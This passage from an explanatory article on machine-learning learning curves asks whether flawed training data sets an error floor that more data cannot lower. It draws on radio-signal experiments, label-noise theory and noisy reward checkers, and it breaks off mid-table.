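# Learning Curves in Deep Learning: Whether Data Quality Sets a Ceiling That More Data Cannot Raise

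## What a learning curve shows and what data quality means

A learning curve is a graph of how well a machine-learning model performs on cases outside its training data, plotted against the number of examples it was trained on. Researchers in deep learning, the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks with many layers, draw these curves for tasks such as speech recognition, translation and image classification. Error usually falls fast at first, then more and more slowly. It is harder to know whether error would keep falling as more examples are added or level off at some value. If flaws in the examples cause it to level off, someone with 100,000 mediocre examples would do better to repair them than to buy a million more from the same supplier.

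Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, trace the idea to the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who in 1885 counted the repetitions it took to memorise longer and longer lists of meaningless syllables. In machine learning, a learning curve shows how a model's average error on new examples changes with n, the number of training examples. The training and test examples are drawn at random from the same source, and the error is averaged over many possible training sets of size n because a single draw may be lucky. In practice nobody has the whole source, so researchers train on random subsets of the data they have and test each model on a portion they held back.

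Many practitioners also use "learning curve" for the training curve, which plots performance against training time. Mohr and van Rijn (2022), in *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning*, explain why the two graphs look alike but mean different things. Along a training curve, the number of examples stays fixed and the model goes over them repeatedly. When the curve flattens, the model has learned what it can from that set, but the flattening doesn't show what new examples would add.

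An experiment can easily confuse the effect of more data with the effect of longer training. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained a small model to pick one of several named options, such as the department that should handle a support ticket. Accuracy rose from 74.3% with 143 training rows to 86.9% with 2,818. But every run made four passes over its rows, so the smallest run adjusted the model's weights 12 times and the largest 160 times. Some of the gain might have come from longer training. When they gave small subsets as many adjustments as the full set, accuracy rose by 1.9 points, a difference that chance could produce in single runs.

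A third graph, which plots model performance against release date, can also cause confusion. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, discuss OpenAI's figures for 13 of its models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The measure is log-perplexity, which is lower when a model better predicts each next piece of text. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Data, model size and training methods can all change between releases, so the steeper fall is evidence of progress, but we cannot tell from it how much of that progress came from more data.

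### The formula

The usual description of a learning curve has three constants:

error(n) = c + a·n^(−b)

The second term shrinks as n grows. The constant a sets its scale, and the exponent b sets how fast it shrinks. The constant c is the floor that error approaches as the amount of data of a fixed quality grows without bound. For accuracy, the same limit is a ceiling.

Take a curve with a = 2, b = 0.3 and a floor of 5%.

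| Training examples | Shrinking term | Floor | Error | Floor's share of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25.2% | 5% | 30.2% | 17% |
| 100,000 | 6.3% | 5% | 11.3% | 44% |
| 10 million | 1.6% | 5% | 6.6% | 76% |

Each hundredfold increase in data cuts the shrinking term to a quarter of its previous value but leaves c unchanged. The first increase removes 19 points of error, the second removes fewer than five, and a third, to a billion examples, would remove just over one. On this curve, halving a, perhaps through a better network design, reduces error as much as using ten times the data. If b were 0.5 instead of 0.3, the same reduction would take four times the data.

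Mohr and van Rijn call a curve saturated once it stays within a small tolerance of its limit. The number of examples this takes depends heavily on the tolerance. The curve in the table comes within one percentage point of its floor at about 47 million examples and within a tenth of a point at about 100 billion.

Viering and Loog report that studies of fitted curves often favour the power law, but in one study of decision trees an exponential decay towards a floor fitted best on 64 datasets and the power law on only 13. Both formulas include a floor, so whether there is a limit does not depend on which is right. Some curves fit neither. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) drew learning curves for 28 learning methods on 265 classification datasets. They found that about 14% of the curves got worse with more data at some point or failed to show steadily diminishing returns, by a statistically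 significant margin. The rate was 1.5% for decision trees and 27.9% for a simple type of neural network. Most of the datasets were small tables, far below the scale of modern deep learning.

### Irreducible error, excess error and the floor

Some error would remain even for a perfect predictor, because the inputs do not always settle the answer. This is the irreducible error, or Bayes error: the lowest error that any predictor could reach from the given inputs. For a question with two possible answers, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, give the standard formula:

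irreducible error = average over inputs x of min(η(x), 1 − η(x))

Here η(x) is the probability that the answer is "yes" for a case that looks like x. The best policy is to give the more likely answer, which is wrong whenever the less likely answer is true. If half of all cases are clear-cut and the other half split 80 to 20, this policy is wrong on 20% of the second half, so the irreducible error is 10%.

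The lowest achievable error depends on the inputs and on how the right answer is decided. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs, took its labels from the search terms used to find the original pictures, and people then filtered out mistakes after the pictures had been shrunk. For a later version, CIFAR-10H, about 50 people classified each shrunken test image. Ushio and colleagues point out that the limit computed from those votes is higher than the error a modern network achieves on the original labels. A true limit can't be higher than an error already achieved, but this estimate is because the voters had less information than the search terms had supplied.

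Excess error is the error above the irreducible error, and more data may reduce only part of it. Suppose the irreducible error in the worked example is 3%. At 10 million examples, the model's 6.6% error then consists of 3 points that no predictor could avoid, 1.6 points that more data would gradually remove, and 2 points of excess error that belong to the floor and would remain.

A floor can have several causes that look the same on a graph. Ambiguous inputs set the irreducible part, and wrong labels or the wrong kind of examples can add to it. The model may also be too small to represent the pattern, however much data it gets. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) attributes the constant either to noise in the data or to a model that cannot match the truth. These causes need different remedies, since a bigger network does nothing for a blurred photograph and sharper photographs do little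 when the network is too small.

### The 2017 measurements

Much of the current understanding of learning curves comes from *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017). The group, at the Chinese technology company Baidu, took subsets of large training sets, each roughly twice the size of the one before, with the largest 100 to 1,000 times the size of the smallest. It searched for the best-performing network at each size, which took about 50 years of processor time in total. In translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, error fell as a power of the number of training examples. The right-hand column below is calculated from the exponents.

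| Task | Measure | Exponent b | Extra data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Wrong first guesses | 0.309 | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | Wrong characters | 0.299 | 10 times |
| Translation | Wrong tokens | 0.128 | 225 times |
| Predicting the next character | Loss | 0.094 | 1,600 times |
| Predicting the next word | Loss | 0.066 | 36,000 times |

Changes to the network's design moved a curve up or down but left its steepness alone.

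These exponents are much smaller than the 0.5 or 1 of classical theory. Hutter offers a toy explanation in which a learner only memorises, and so errs only on items it has not seen before. If a few items are common and a very long tail is rare, as with words in a language, new rare items keep turning up. When the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to i^(−(α+1)), error falls with exponent b = α/(1+α). With α at 0.1, b is about 0.09, which happens to be close to the measured figures for text. The labels in this toy model are always right, so error can fall very slowly even when nothing stops it from eventually approaching zero.

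Hestness and colleagues divided the learning curve into three regions. In the small-data region, a model does no better than guessing, as their image classifiers did with fewer than about 25 images per class. In the power-law region, each new example reduces error by a predictable amount. In the irreducible-error region, the curve is flat. Their "irreducible error" includes both the Bayes error and the effect of mislabelled examples. A follow-up, *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019), attributed the flat region to randomness in the data.

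None of the real applications in the 2017 study reached that last region, which the group confirmed only on toy problems. The group did see networks of fixed size run out of capacity. A speech model with 1.7 million parameters (adjustable weights) stopped improving at about 170 hours of audio and one with 6 million at about 860 hours, while a model with 87 million stayed close to the trend for much longer. Someone with only the smallest model might well have blamed the quality of the recordings. Viering and Loog add that the study did not test other formulas or report how well the power law fitted, so the straight middle stretch is less certain than the sketch suggests.

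In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI extended the approach to images, video and mathematics. They mostly varied model size and computation, not the amount of data. They fitted a floor in each of those domains but could not get a meaningful estimate of one for ordinary text, even from the largest language models of the time.

### Three places where quality can fail

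*Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) summarizes data quality in one number, a "data deficiency" that is zero for perfect data and grows without limit as the data get worse. In its simplest version, each measurement is the true value plus some noise. A single number is convenient in a formula, but it combines defects that affect the floor in different ways.

*Approximate label symmetries improve data efficiency* (2026), a paper on machine learning for chemistry and materials, describes an error floor that more data cannot lower. The floor is zero when every label is exact and above zero when labels are noisy or inconsistent. The paper's method creates extra training examples by reflecting each input about a point and giving the mirror image the same label. Because the symmetry is only approximate, these labels are always slightly off in the same way, so a floor appears even though the errors are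 not random.

Wrong labels in the test set separately cap the measured score, whatever the model has learned. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%. Khan and Misri put the cap in their own test near 97%, based on how often a second labelling model disagreed with the answer key. But their fitted curve levelled off at 99.9%, so an error floor read from a fitted curve may be wrong.

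Inputs can also be flawed, through blur, noise or missing measurements. *Scaling Laws For Deep Learning Based Image Reconstruction* (2022) analyzes a simplified case in which a model must recover a clean signal from a noisy one. The error is the sum of a floor set by the noise and a term that shrinks as examples are added, so more examples barely help once that term is small compared with the floor. If the signals the model receives in use are equally noisy, this floor is the irreducible error, and when the curve flattens there, no model could do much better with those inputs.

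The last kind of defect is a mismatch between the training distribution, from which the examples are drawn, and the cases the model must handle in use. Even if every label is correct and every input is clear, the examples may not represent those cases. Henighan and colleagues trained models on generated mathematics problems with a difficulty setting between 3 and 10, then tested them at 12. A model's performance on the harder problems depended mostly on its performance on problems like those it had trained on. Among models that performed equally well on the training-level problems, larger ones had no further advantage on the harder ones. A learning curve can fail to show this defect at all. All 1,065 of Khan and Misri's test items came from the same language model that wrote the training rows, so the curve cannot show how their system would handle messages from real customers.

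### Why accuracy and loss level off at different points

Accuracy is the share of cases in which a model's top answer is right. Loss, in most of this work, is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, averaged over cases. Suppose that, among cases that look alike, 80% belong to class A and 20% to class B. A model that gives A a probability of 60% picks A every time and is right 80% of the time, which no model can beat. Its loss is 0.59. A model that gives A the correct 80% has the same accuracy and a loss of 0.50, the lowest possible. As the model's probability for A rises from 60% to 80%, the accuracy curve is flat while the loss curve is still falling.

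Loss has its own version of the split between irreducible and excess error. Henighan and colleagues write it as

loss = entropy of the data + divergence between the data and the model

where entropy is the unpredictability that would remain for a perfect model and the divergence measures how far the actual model falls short of that. They also found the opposite order of events. They took networks trained to generate small images and retrained them to classify photographs. As the networks grew, the loss on generating images bent towards its floor, but classification kept improving along a straight power law. The sizes involved make this less odd than it sounds. By their fit, a 32-by-32-pixel image carries about 6,800 units of unpredictable detail, whereas a choice among 1,000 classes amounts to at most 6.9. An improvement too small to see in the first figure can be large for the second. A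 plateau in one measure is therefore weak evidence of a plateau in another.

Holding quality fixed means that new examples come from the same source as the old ones, with the same rate and kind of wrong labels, the same defects in the inputs and the same mismatch with the conditions of use. Suppose we keep adding such examples without end, and the model is large enough that its size doesn't limit performance. Does the error then approach a limit above the irreducible error?

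## The view that data quality sets a ceiling

The case for answering yes consists of three premises and a conclusion.

1. As the training set grows, a trained network approaches the best predictor for its training distribution.
2. More data of the same kind leaves the training distribution unchanged.
3. Defects in the data make that predictor worse, in the conditions of use, than the best predictor for those conditions.
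4. So performance approaches a limit that more data of the same kind cannot move.

Suppose a company wants a network that sends each support ticket to the right department. The firm that labels its tickets has misread the instructions and marks every refund request from a business customer as a sales query. Those requests make up 4% of all tickets. After a thousand tickets the network makes mistakes of every sort. After a million it makes few other mistakes, but it still sends business refunds to the sales team because that is how they were labelled. Another billion tickets from the same firm would only make it do this more consistently. Its error can't fall below 4%, and a network trained on far fewer, properly labelled tickets could be more accurate.

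In the learning-curve formula, the shrinking term a·n^(−b) is the gap between the network and the best predictor for its training distribution. The floor c is the error that this predictor makes in use. The argument does not establish how high the floor is or how many examples it takes before the floor matters. A ceiling of 99.99% accuracy that takes a trillion examples to reach would be consistent with all four lines of the argument but would have almost no practical importance.

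Premise 1 is the claim that networks, as people train them, have the property statisticians call consistency. A network that is too small for its task lacks this property. A network that trains until it reproduces every label, including the wrong ones, may also fail to reach the best predictor. The dispute over whether networks average over label noise or memorise it is therefore about premise 1. So is much of the argument over whether an observed plateau is a true limit, since a curve can flatten while the network is still far from the best predictor for its data.

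Premise 2 seems true because "the same kind" means "from the same distribution". In practice, though, new data seldom comes from exactly the same distribution as the old data. A company that collects more web pages or signs up more hospitals gets new kinds of cases as well as more of the old ones, so anyone who applies the argument to real data has to check how different the new cases are.

Most of the disagreement concerns premise 3, because some defects don't change the best predictor. If the labelling firm had mislabelled a random tenth of the tickets, the right department would still be the most common label for every type of ticket. People who think more data can make up for poor data accept premises 1 and 2 but deny premise 3 for such errors. They disagree with believers in a ceiling about whether label errors cancel out or mislead. Blurred or noisy inputs don't support premise 3 either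 if the inputs will be just as poor in use, since the limit is then the irreducible error. Researchers who prefer unfiltered data for large models object to the word "defects", because material that looks like rubbish may resemble inputs the model is given later.

Premise 3 is easiest to defend when the training examples plainly differ from the conditions of use. The best-known experiments on the ceiling come from radio engineering and test this situation.

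### Recognising a radio signal

A signal's modulation is the agreed way a transmitter changes a steady radio wave to send a message, as in AM or FM radio. Binary phase-shift keying switches the wave between two phases, one for 0 and one for 1. Quadrature phase-shift keying has four phases, so each step carries two bits. The schemes 16-QAM and 64-QAM vary the wave's strength and phase together, with 16 or 64 combinations. They carry more bits per step, but the combinations lie closer together, so noise makes them easier to confuse. A receiver that picks up an unknown signal has to work out the modulation before it can read the message. In the machine-learning version of this task, the network receives a short stretch of the wave, as 1,024 pairs of numbers, and picks one modulation from a fixed list.

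Clark and Michaels (2022), in *Quantifying and Extrapolating Data Needs in Radio Frequency Machine Learning*, used the task to ask how many examples a network needs to reach a given accuracy. *Training from Zero* (Clark and Michaels, 2024) is the journal version, with the same numbers. Radio suits the question because the experimenters run the transmitter, so they know the correct label for every example. Clark and Michaels borrow a three-part description of data quality: whether the data contain the information sought, whether the labels are correct, and how closely the variety of the examples matches the test cases. They made sure that every training set contained the information and had correct labels. Only the match varies, so the study tests the ceiling argument for mismatched data but not for wrong labels.

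They used three training sets:

- **Recorded signals.** Over four months in 2019, the group sent signals between two radios at a Virginia Tech farm, along one path of about 110 metres in plain view and another of about a kilometre with natural obstacles. This gave more than 2.1 million examples of each modulation.
- **Synthetic signals.** The same software produced the same waveforms but wrote them to a file instead of sending them through the air. Clark and Michaels then added three distortions: an error in the frequency, an error in the sampling speed, and noise. They measured how often each amount of distortion occurred in the recordings and imitated those proportions.
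- **Augmented signals.** Here they applied the same three distortions to the real recordings, so that each example kept the marks of real equipment and real air.

The synthetic signals were therefore a careful imitation, but they lacked any effects that the software did not include. For example, a radio handles the wave as two components that should be equally strong and exactly a quarter of a cycle apart. In real hardware they never quite are, so a faint mirror image of the signal leaks into the result. Echoes, moving objects and stray emissions from other devices also alter the signal, and all of these effects change over time.

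Clark and Michaels used one network design for all three of their problems and assumed that computing power was not a constraint. The easiest problem was to distinguish the two phase-shift schemes from each other and from noise. The five-class problem added 16-QAM and 64-QAM, and the ten-class problem added AM, FM and three schemes that shift the wave's frequency. They tested every network on recorded signals it had not seen in training.

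### What happened as the training sets grew

For each training set, Clark and Michaels trained networks on different amounts of data and fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of n, the number of examples per class:

accuracy = a + s·log10(n)

Each tenfold increase in n adds the same amount, s. The lines for the ten-class problem give these results.

| Training signals | Accuracy at 1 million examples per class | Examples per class for 90% accuracy |
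|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 81% | 5.25 million |
| Augmented | 76% | 7.04 million |
| Synthetic | 20% | No number is enough |

Random guessing would score 10%. By these figures, ten times as much data adds about 12 points of accuracy with recorded signals and about 16 with augmented ones. Clark and Michaels had drawn such curves in two 2021 papers: *Training data augmentation for deep learning radio frequency systems*, with Hauser and Headley, and *Quantifying Dataset Quality in Radio Frequency Machine Learning*.

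The line fitted to the synthetic data is almost flat. Clark and Michaels scored each fit on a scale where 0 is perfect and a value near 1 means that the line predicts accuracy no better than the average would. On the ten-class problem the recorded signals scored 0.15, the augmented signals 0.27 and the synthetic signals 0.99, so knowing the amount of synthetic data was almost no help in predicting a network's accuracy. The result was the same on the easiest problem, which had three classes. The synthetic line there slopes upwards very slightly, and extending it to near-perfect accuracy would take 6.42 × 10^224 examples per class, compared with roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

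The network design can't be the cause, because the same design reached 81% with a million recorded examples per class. The networks trained on synthetic signals had also learned from them, since in the group's earlier experiments such networks did well on synthetic test signals. They had found a predictor that worked well on their training distribution, as premise 1 requires, and badly on recordings, as premise 3 requires, which makes this a clear example of the ceiling argument.

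### A ceiling or a price

Clark and Michaels suggest measuring a dataset's quality by the number of examples needed to reach a chosen accuracy. For 90% accuracy on the ten-class problem, that number is 5.25 million for recorded signals, 7.04 million for augmented signals and infinite for synthetic ones. Both sides of the debate can cite the study, because at this accuracy more data can make up for the lower quality of augmented signals but not of synthetic ones.

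The synthetic signals support the view that data quality sets a ceiling. Their labels were all correct, their distortions matched the recordings in three respects, and they could be generated in any quantity, but adding more did not help. The augmented signals support the view that lower-quality data is only less efficient, so more of it can make up the difference. They started out behind but kept improving as examples were added. At 90% accuracy, 7.04 million augmented examples have an effective sample size of 5.25 million, so each is worth about three-quarters of a recorded example. Augmented examples are therefore the better buy if they cost less than three-quarters as much as recorded ones.

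The augmented result is weaker evidence than it looks because it relies on a straight-line fit. A straight line can only represent accuracy that never improves with more data or accuracy that rises without limit, even past 100%. If augmented signals had a ceiling of 93%, this method would not reveal it. The 90% mark also lies beyond the measurements, since 5.25 million examples per class is more than twice the number the group had recorded.

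The ratio of augmented to recorded examples needed for the same accuracy isn't constant either. By the fitted lines, it takes about twice as many augmented examples as recorded ones to reach 81% accuracy, but only a third more to reach 90%. The lines cross at around 18 million examples per class, and beyond that they predict higher accuracy from augmented examples than from the same number of recorded ones. The crossing probably comes from extrapolating two straight lines too far, since it would be odd if altered copies of recordings taught a network more about recordings than new recordings do.

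So the evidence for a ceiling is strong for the synthetic signals, but the question is open for the augmented signals. This difference fits premise 3 fairly well. The augmented signals kept the effects of hardware and air that the network would encounter in the test, so the best predictor for them was probably close to the best predictor for recordings. The synthetic signals left those effects out, so the network could not learn the effects from any number of them.

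### Where the curve for recorded signals would end

The recorded training signals came from the same campaign as the test signals, so premise 3 fails for them, and the argument gives no reason to expect a limit above the irreducible error. Clark and Michaels tried to estimate how much data near-perfect accuracy would take, and their answers show the risk of extrapolating.

In the 2021 work, the group fitted the ten-class results with a straight line and with an S-shaped curve that levels off towards a maximum. Both fits used the full range of data, yet the straight line predicted that 90% accuracy would take roughly a tenth of the examples that the S-shaped curve predicted. Someone who trusted the line might therefore collect far too little data. The group found that the line suits lower accuracies, while the S-shaped curve describes the results better near the maximum.

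Later papers contain further evidence against the straight line. Clark and Michaels found that the measured accuracies miss the line in the same direction at both ends of the data range, so the points follow a curve. A line fitted to a small amount of data will therefore badly underestimate how much data is needed for high accuracy.

To avoid the bend in the accuracy curve, they looked for a score that rises more evenly. They borrowed three from transfer learning, the practice of adapting a network trained on one task to another, where engineers use such scores to choose which network to adapt. Negative conditional entropy measures how much uncertainty about the true class remains once you know the network's guess. LEEP does much the same with the network's full set of probabilities. LogME measures how well a simple linear model can recover the true class from the network's output.

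The forecast then takes three steps. First they plot the score against the logarithm of the number of examples and fit a line. Then they work out what score a nearly perfect network would get, by taking the true answers and adding just enough random disturbance to make one in 100,000 wrong. Finally they read off the number of examples at which the line reaches that score. For recorded signals and ten classes, the forecasts are:

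| Quantity fitted | Examples per class for 99.999% accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy itself | 34.2 million |
| LEEP | 430 million |
| Negative conditional entropy | 514 million |
| LogME | 1.6 × 10^21 |

The four forecasts start from the same trained networks, but the largest is nearly 50 trillion times the smallest. Clark and Michaels expect the LogME forecast to be too high and the other three to be too low. For a project with little data, they recommend the midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, between the negative conditional entropy forecast and the LogME forecast. Here that is about 900 trillion examples per class.

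They also calculated how long it would take to collect this much data. Recording 514 million examples of each of the ten modulations, one after another at 10,000 samples a second, would take 33 years and fill 19 terabytes. At that rate the midpoint forecast would take about 59 million years. The five-class problem needs more data than the ten-class one, at 4.45 billion examples per class and 144 years, because two of its five classes are 16-QAM and 64-QAM, which look the same once the noise is strong enough. In the ten-class problem they are only two of ten. If the noise has wiped out the difference between them, no amount of training will restore it, so the target of 99.999% is probably out of reach.

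Clark and Michaels advise changing the network or the training method until accuracy rises faster with data, rather than starting to record. In the doctoral dissertation *The Importance of Data in RF Machine Learning*, Clark (2022) also recommends using such forecasts to guide refinement of the approach when it needs more real data than anyone can collect. Every number in the table holds only for one network and one training method, and a ceiling estimated from such a table would have the same limitation.

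### Newer radio experiments

Radio engineers still train models on synthetic signals, for reasons of quality as well as cost. *RF-GPT* (2026), a paper on a model that describes images of the radio spectrum in words, lists these reasons. Captions for real recordings need an expert and are often unreliable, and some of the facts they should contain are held in the proprietary software of mobile-phone masts. Recordings also include few of the rare cases that matter most. Synthetic signals have exact labels and can cover as many conditions as the engineers choose, but they match real conditions less closely than recordings do. People who say that better data would raise the ceiling therefore need to specify which aspect of quality they mean.

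Improving the generator can narrow the gap. *Studying the Role of Synthetic Data for Machine Learning-based Wireless Networks* (2026) forecast traffic at 100 Wi-Fi access points, training two types of neural network on synthetic records built from 1, 7 or 15 days of real measurements. Forecasting errors fell modestly as more real days went into the generator, but networks trained on 30 days of real data remained better. That comparison slightly favors the real data, because even the best synthetic records drew on only 15 days of it. Still, the results suggest that the limit on synthetic data depends on what its makers know about the real data.

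The recent study most similar to Clark and Michaels's is *CorteXforge* (Joly, Cardoso and Gorce, 2026), which uses a larger set of 24 modulations. The researchers trained a network of 4.9 million parameters on RadioML, a widely used collection of synthetic signals. On held-back synthetic signals, its accuracy was 61.4% averaged over all noise levels and more than 90% when the signal was strong. They then tested it on almost 3 million signals that they had sent between radios in a shielded room, with the same 24 modulations in the same format. Accuracy fell to 23.2%. The network kept giving the same few answers, and its accuracy did not clearly improve as the signals got stronger, so noise alone can't explain the drop.

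Joly and colleagues used only one size of synthetic training set, so they measured a gap but could not test for a plateau. The gap is still what one would expect from the plateau in the earlier study, and it appeared with a different network, different radios and synthetic signals from a different source.

In their last experiment, they took the network trained on synthetic signals and trained it further on recorded ones, using anything from 0.1% of the recorded training set to all of it. They compared it with a new network trained only on the same recordings. The pretrained network did as well or better at every size, and its lead was largest when recordings were scarce. Premise 2 no longer applies when recordings are added, because they are a different kind of data from the synthetic signals. The ceiling applied only to the synthetic signals used alone, and those signals still reduced the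 number of recordings the network needed.

Joly and colleagues used one receiver only for testing, so the network could not have learned that device's quirks during training. All the receivers were in the same shielded room, however, so the result may not hold on a city street.

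## The view that poor data only costs more data

According to the fitted lines in the radio study, extra data could make up for the lower quality of the augmented signals. Some researchers expect most poor data to behave this way. They argue that a noisy example carries less information than a clean one but still carries some, so enough noisy examples will teach a network as much as a smaller number of clean ones. They therefore reject premise 3 of the ceiling argument for random errors.

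In the learning-curve formula, this view puts quality inside the shrinking term:

error(n) = c + a·(r·n)^(−b)

Here r is the value of one poor example as a fraction of a clean one, r·n is the effective sample size, and the floor c is the same as for clean data. With the earlier curve (a = 2, b = 0.3 and a floor of 5%) and r = 0.36, noisy data gives 2.3 points more error than clean data at 100,000 examples and 0.6 points more at 10 million. If noise also raised the floor, the gap would level off above zero. An experimenter can therefore test the view by training on clean and noisy data at several sizes and checking whether the gap keeps shrinking toward zero.

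### What a randomly flipped label is worth

In the standard case, there are two classes and the labeller gives the wrong one with probability η, regardless of the example. Suppose a learner must choose between the right rule and a rule that is wrong on 10% of cases. With perfect labels, the right rule never disagrees with a label and the wrong rule disagrees 10% of the time. If the labeller flips 40% of the labels (η = 0.4), the right rule disagrees with 40% of them. The wrong rule disagrees with 42%, made up of the correct labels on the cases it gets wrong (0.1 × 0.6) and the flipped labels on the rest (0.9 × 0.4). The right rule still disagrees with fewer labels, but the gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 2.

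In general, a rule that is wrong on a share d of cases disagrees with noisy labels at the rate η + d·(1 − 2η), so noise multiplies the lead by 1 − 2η. The learner sees only a sample of n labels, and the random error in a rate measured on a sample shrinks as 1/√n. Detecting a lead one-fifth the size takes 25 times as many labels. This gives

noisy examples needed per clean example = 1/(1 − 2η)²

and an effective sample size of n·(1 − 2η)².

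| Labels flipped | Remaining signal, 1 − 2η | Noisy examples per clean example |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100 |
| 49% | 0.02 | 2,500 |

When 50% of the labels are flipped at random, they carry no information about the right answer, so no number of them is enough. The formula assumes that random variation in the measurements is about the same with and without the flips, which suits tasks where even clean answers are somewhat unpredictable. If the right rule never errs, a single clean example that contradicts a wrong rule is enough to reject it, and clean labels are worth more than the table shows.

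The argument goes back to Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*. Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries*, credits them with the first study of noisy labels in learning theory. They give the example of a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers from luggage searches that sometimes miss a stash. They proved that choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels works, with high probability, as long as the error rate η is below one half. The number of examples required grows only as a polynomial in 1/(1 − 2η). The learner doesn't need to know η beforehand. It can start by assuming that η is at most 1/4, then 3/8, then 7/16, and stop when the best rule disagrees with clearly fewer labels than the assumed limit allows.

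Angluin and Laird also found that, even for very simple kinds of rule, finding the one that disagrees least with the data can be computationally intractable. So even when the data contain enough information, a practical method may not be able to extract it. They found too that the procedure may settle on the wrong rule if the chance of a labeling error depends on the example.

### Diluting clean labels with random ones

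A deep network learns by adjusting its weights in small steps rather than by comparing rules on a list, and in 2017 it was unclear whether this process would average out errors in the labels. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, kept a set of correctly labelled images and added α randomly labelled images for each one. They trained ordinary networks on the mixture, without trying to find or repair the bad labels, and tested them on clean images.

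| Images | Random labels per clean label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs) | 10 | over 85% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5 | over 70%, counting any of the top five guesses |

In the first row, about 11 labels in every 101 were correct, when about 10 would be correct by chance. Accuracy depended heavily on the type of network. The 91% came from a four-layer convolutional network, a design suited to images, while a perceptron, the simplest kind of network, reached about 40% on the same data.

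Rolnick and colleagues explain the result by how networks train. A network adjusts its weights after each batch of examples, here 128 at a time, by averaging the changes computed from the individual examples. The changes from random labels point in many directions and roughly cancel, while those from the few correct labels point in similar directions and add up. Larger batches should therefore help, and they did. The researchers also simulated a batch of infinite size by training on clean labels with a loss function that included the average effect of the random ones, and accuracy did not fall as the simulated noise increased. The noise weakened the signal without changing its direction, as it must if more data can make up for poor data.

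To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the convolutional network needed about 2,000 clean labels when each came with 10 random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with 50. In the formula, the signal with α random labels per clean one is 1/(1 + α), which falls from 1/11 to 1/51, so the total number of images should rise by a factor of (51/11)², or about 21.5. That means about 9,300 clean labels at the higher noise level, close to the measured 10,000.

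This is only partial evidence that noise leaves the error floor unchanged. The curves for different noise levels came together as the training sets grew, but 90% is a low target for MNIST, where small networks trained on clean labels exceed 99%, so a floor of one or two points would hardly show. At equal size, a clean set also always beat a noisy one. The noise was also of a mild kind, though there was a lot of it, because no wrong label was more common than the right one. When the researchers skewed the random labels towards particular wrong classes, accuracy held up until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the correct one.

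### Random errors in rewards

The same arithmetic appears in work on language models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to a question, a program checks each one, and training makes the answers that passed more likely. The checker may accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). Each training step uses new answers and new check results, so longer training also means more labels.

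Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random mistakes do to this process. The learning signal shrinks by a factor

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

which equals 1 − 2η when both rates are η. If J is above zero, the share of wrong answers heads towards zero, and noise affects only how long this takes. At zero the model learns nothing, and below zero it learns to be wrong. Their experiments on Python problems reproduced the boundary at zero.

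They also show mathematically that the share of wrong answers eventually falls as 1/t², where t is training time, if there are no false negatives, but only as 1/t if there are any. With false negatives, ten times as much training therefore cuts the remaining errors tenfold instead of a hundredfold. The final accuracy is the same in theory, but noise multiplies the training needed by a factor that grows with the accuracy someone wants.

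In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of faulty checkers and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning, although they also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed. In Rad and colleagues' experiments, for instance, a run with a perfect checker solved 20.8% of problems at the first attempt. Runs with J at 0.3 solved 14.6% when most mistakes were false positives and 16.0% when most were false negatives, so J alone doesn't determine the outcome.

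Other studies in the survey disagree about how much noise a model can tolerate. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with reversed rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training with correct rewards. A similarly sized model from another family collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower progress. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that accuracy on programming problems stayed within about one point of the clean result at noise rates up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%, though their confidence intervals allow larger losses. They also show that the simple link between J and the size of the learning signal no longer holds under clipping, a common safeguard that limits how much a single update can change the model.

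Most of these experiments stopped too early to tell whether a run that ended slightly below the run on clean data would have caught up with more training or was approaching a lower limit.

### A scaling law that leaves the floor alone

*Scaling Laws Revisited* expresses the view as a formula for language models. It starts from the Chinchilla law, a widely used scaling law from 2022, and inserts a quality score Q into the data term:

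L = A/N^α + B/(D^β·Q^γ) + E

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). Q is 1 for clean data and falls towards 0 as the data get worse. The floor E doesn't depend on Q, so the formula assumes that data quality cannot change it. Evidence for this assumption has to come from how well the formula fits.

The researchers, at the University of Chicago, made 63 training runs for each of two tasks, testing three dataset sizes at seven quality levels from 0.5 to 1, three times each. The sizes were 500,000, 1 million and 2 million sentence pairs for English-to-German translation, and 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens for next-token prediction on web text. A quality of 0.75 means they damaged a quarter of the samples, blanking out half the tokens in each (translation) or replacing half with random ones (web text). They left the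 test text clean. The table gives the values from one of their two fitting methods, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Task | β | γ | Floor E | γ/β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
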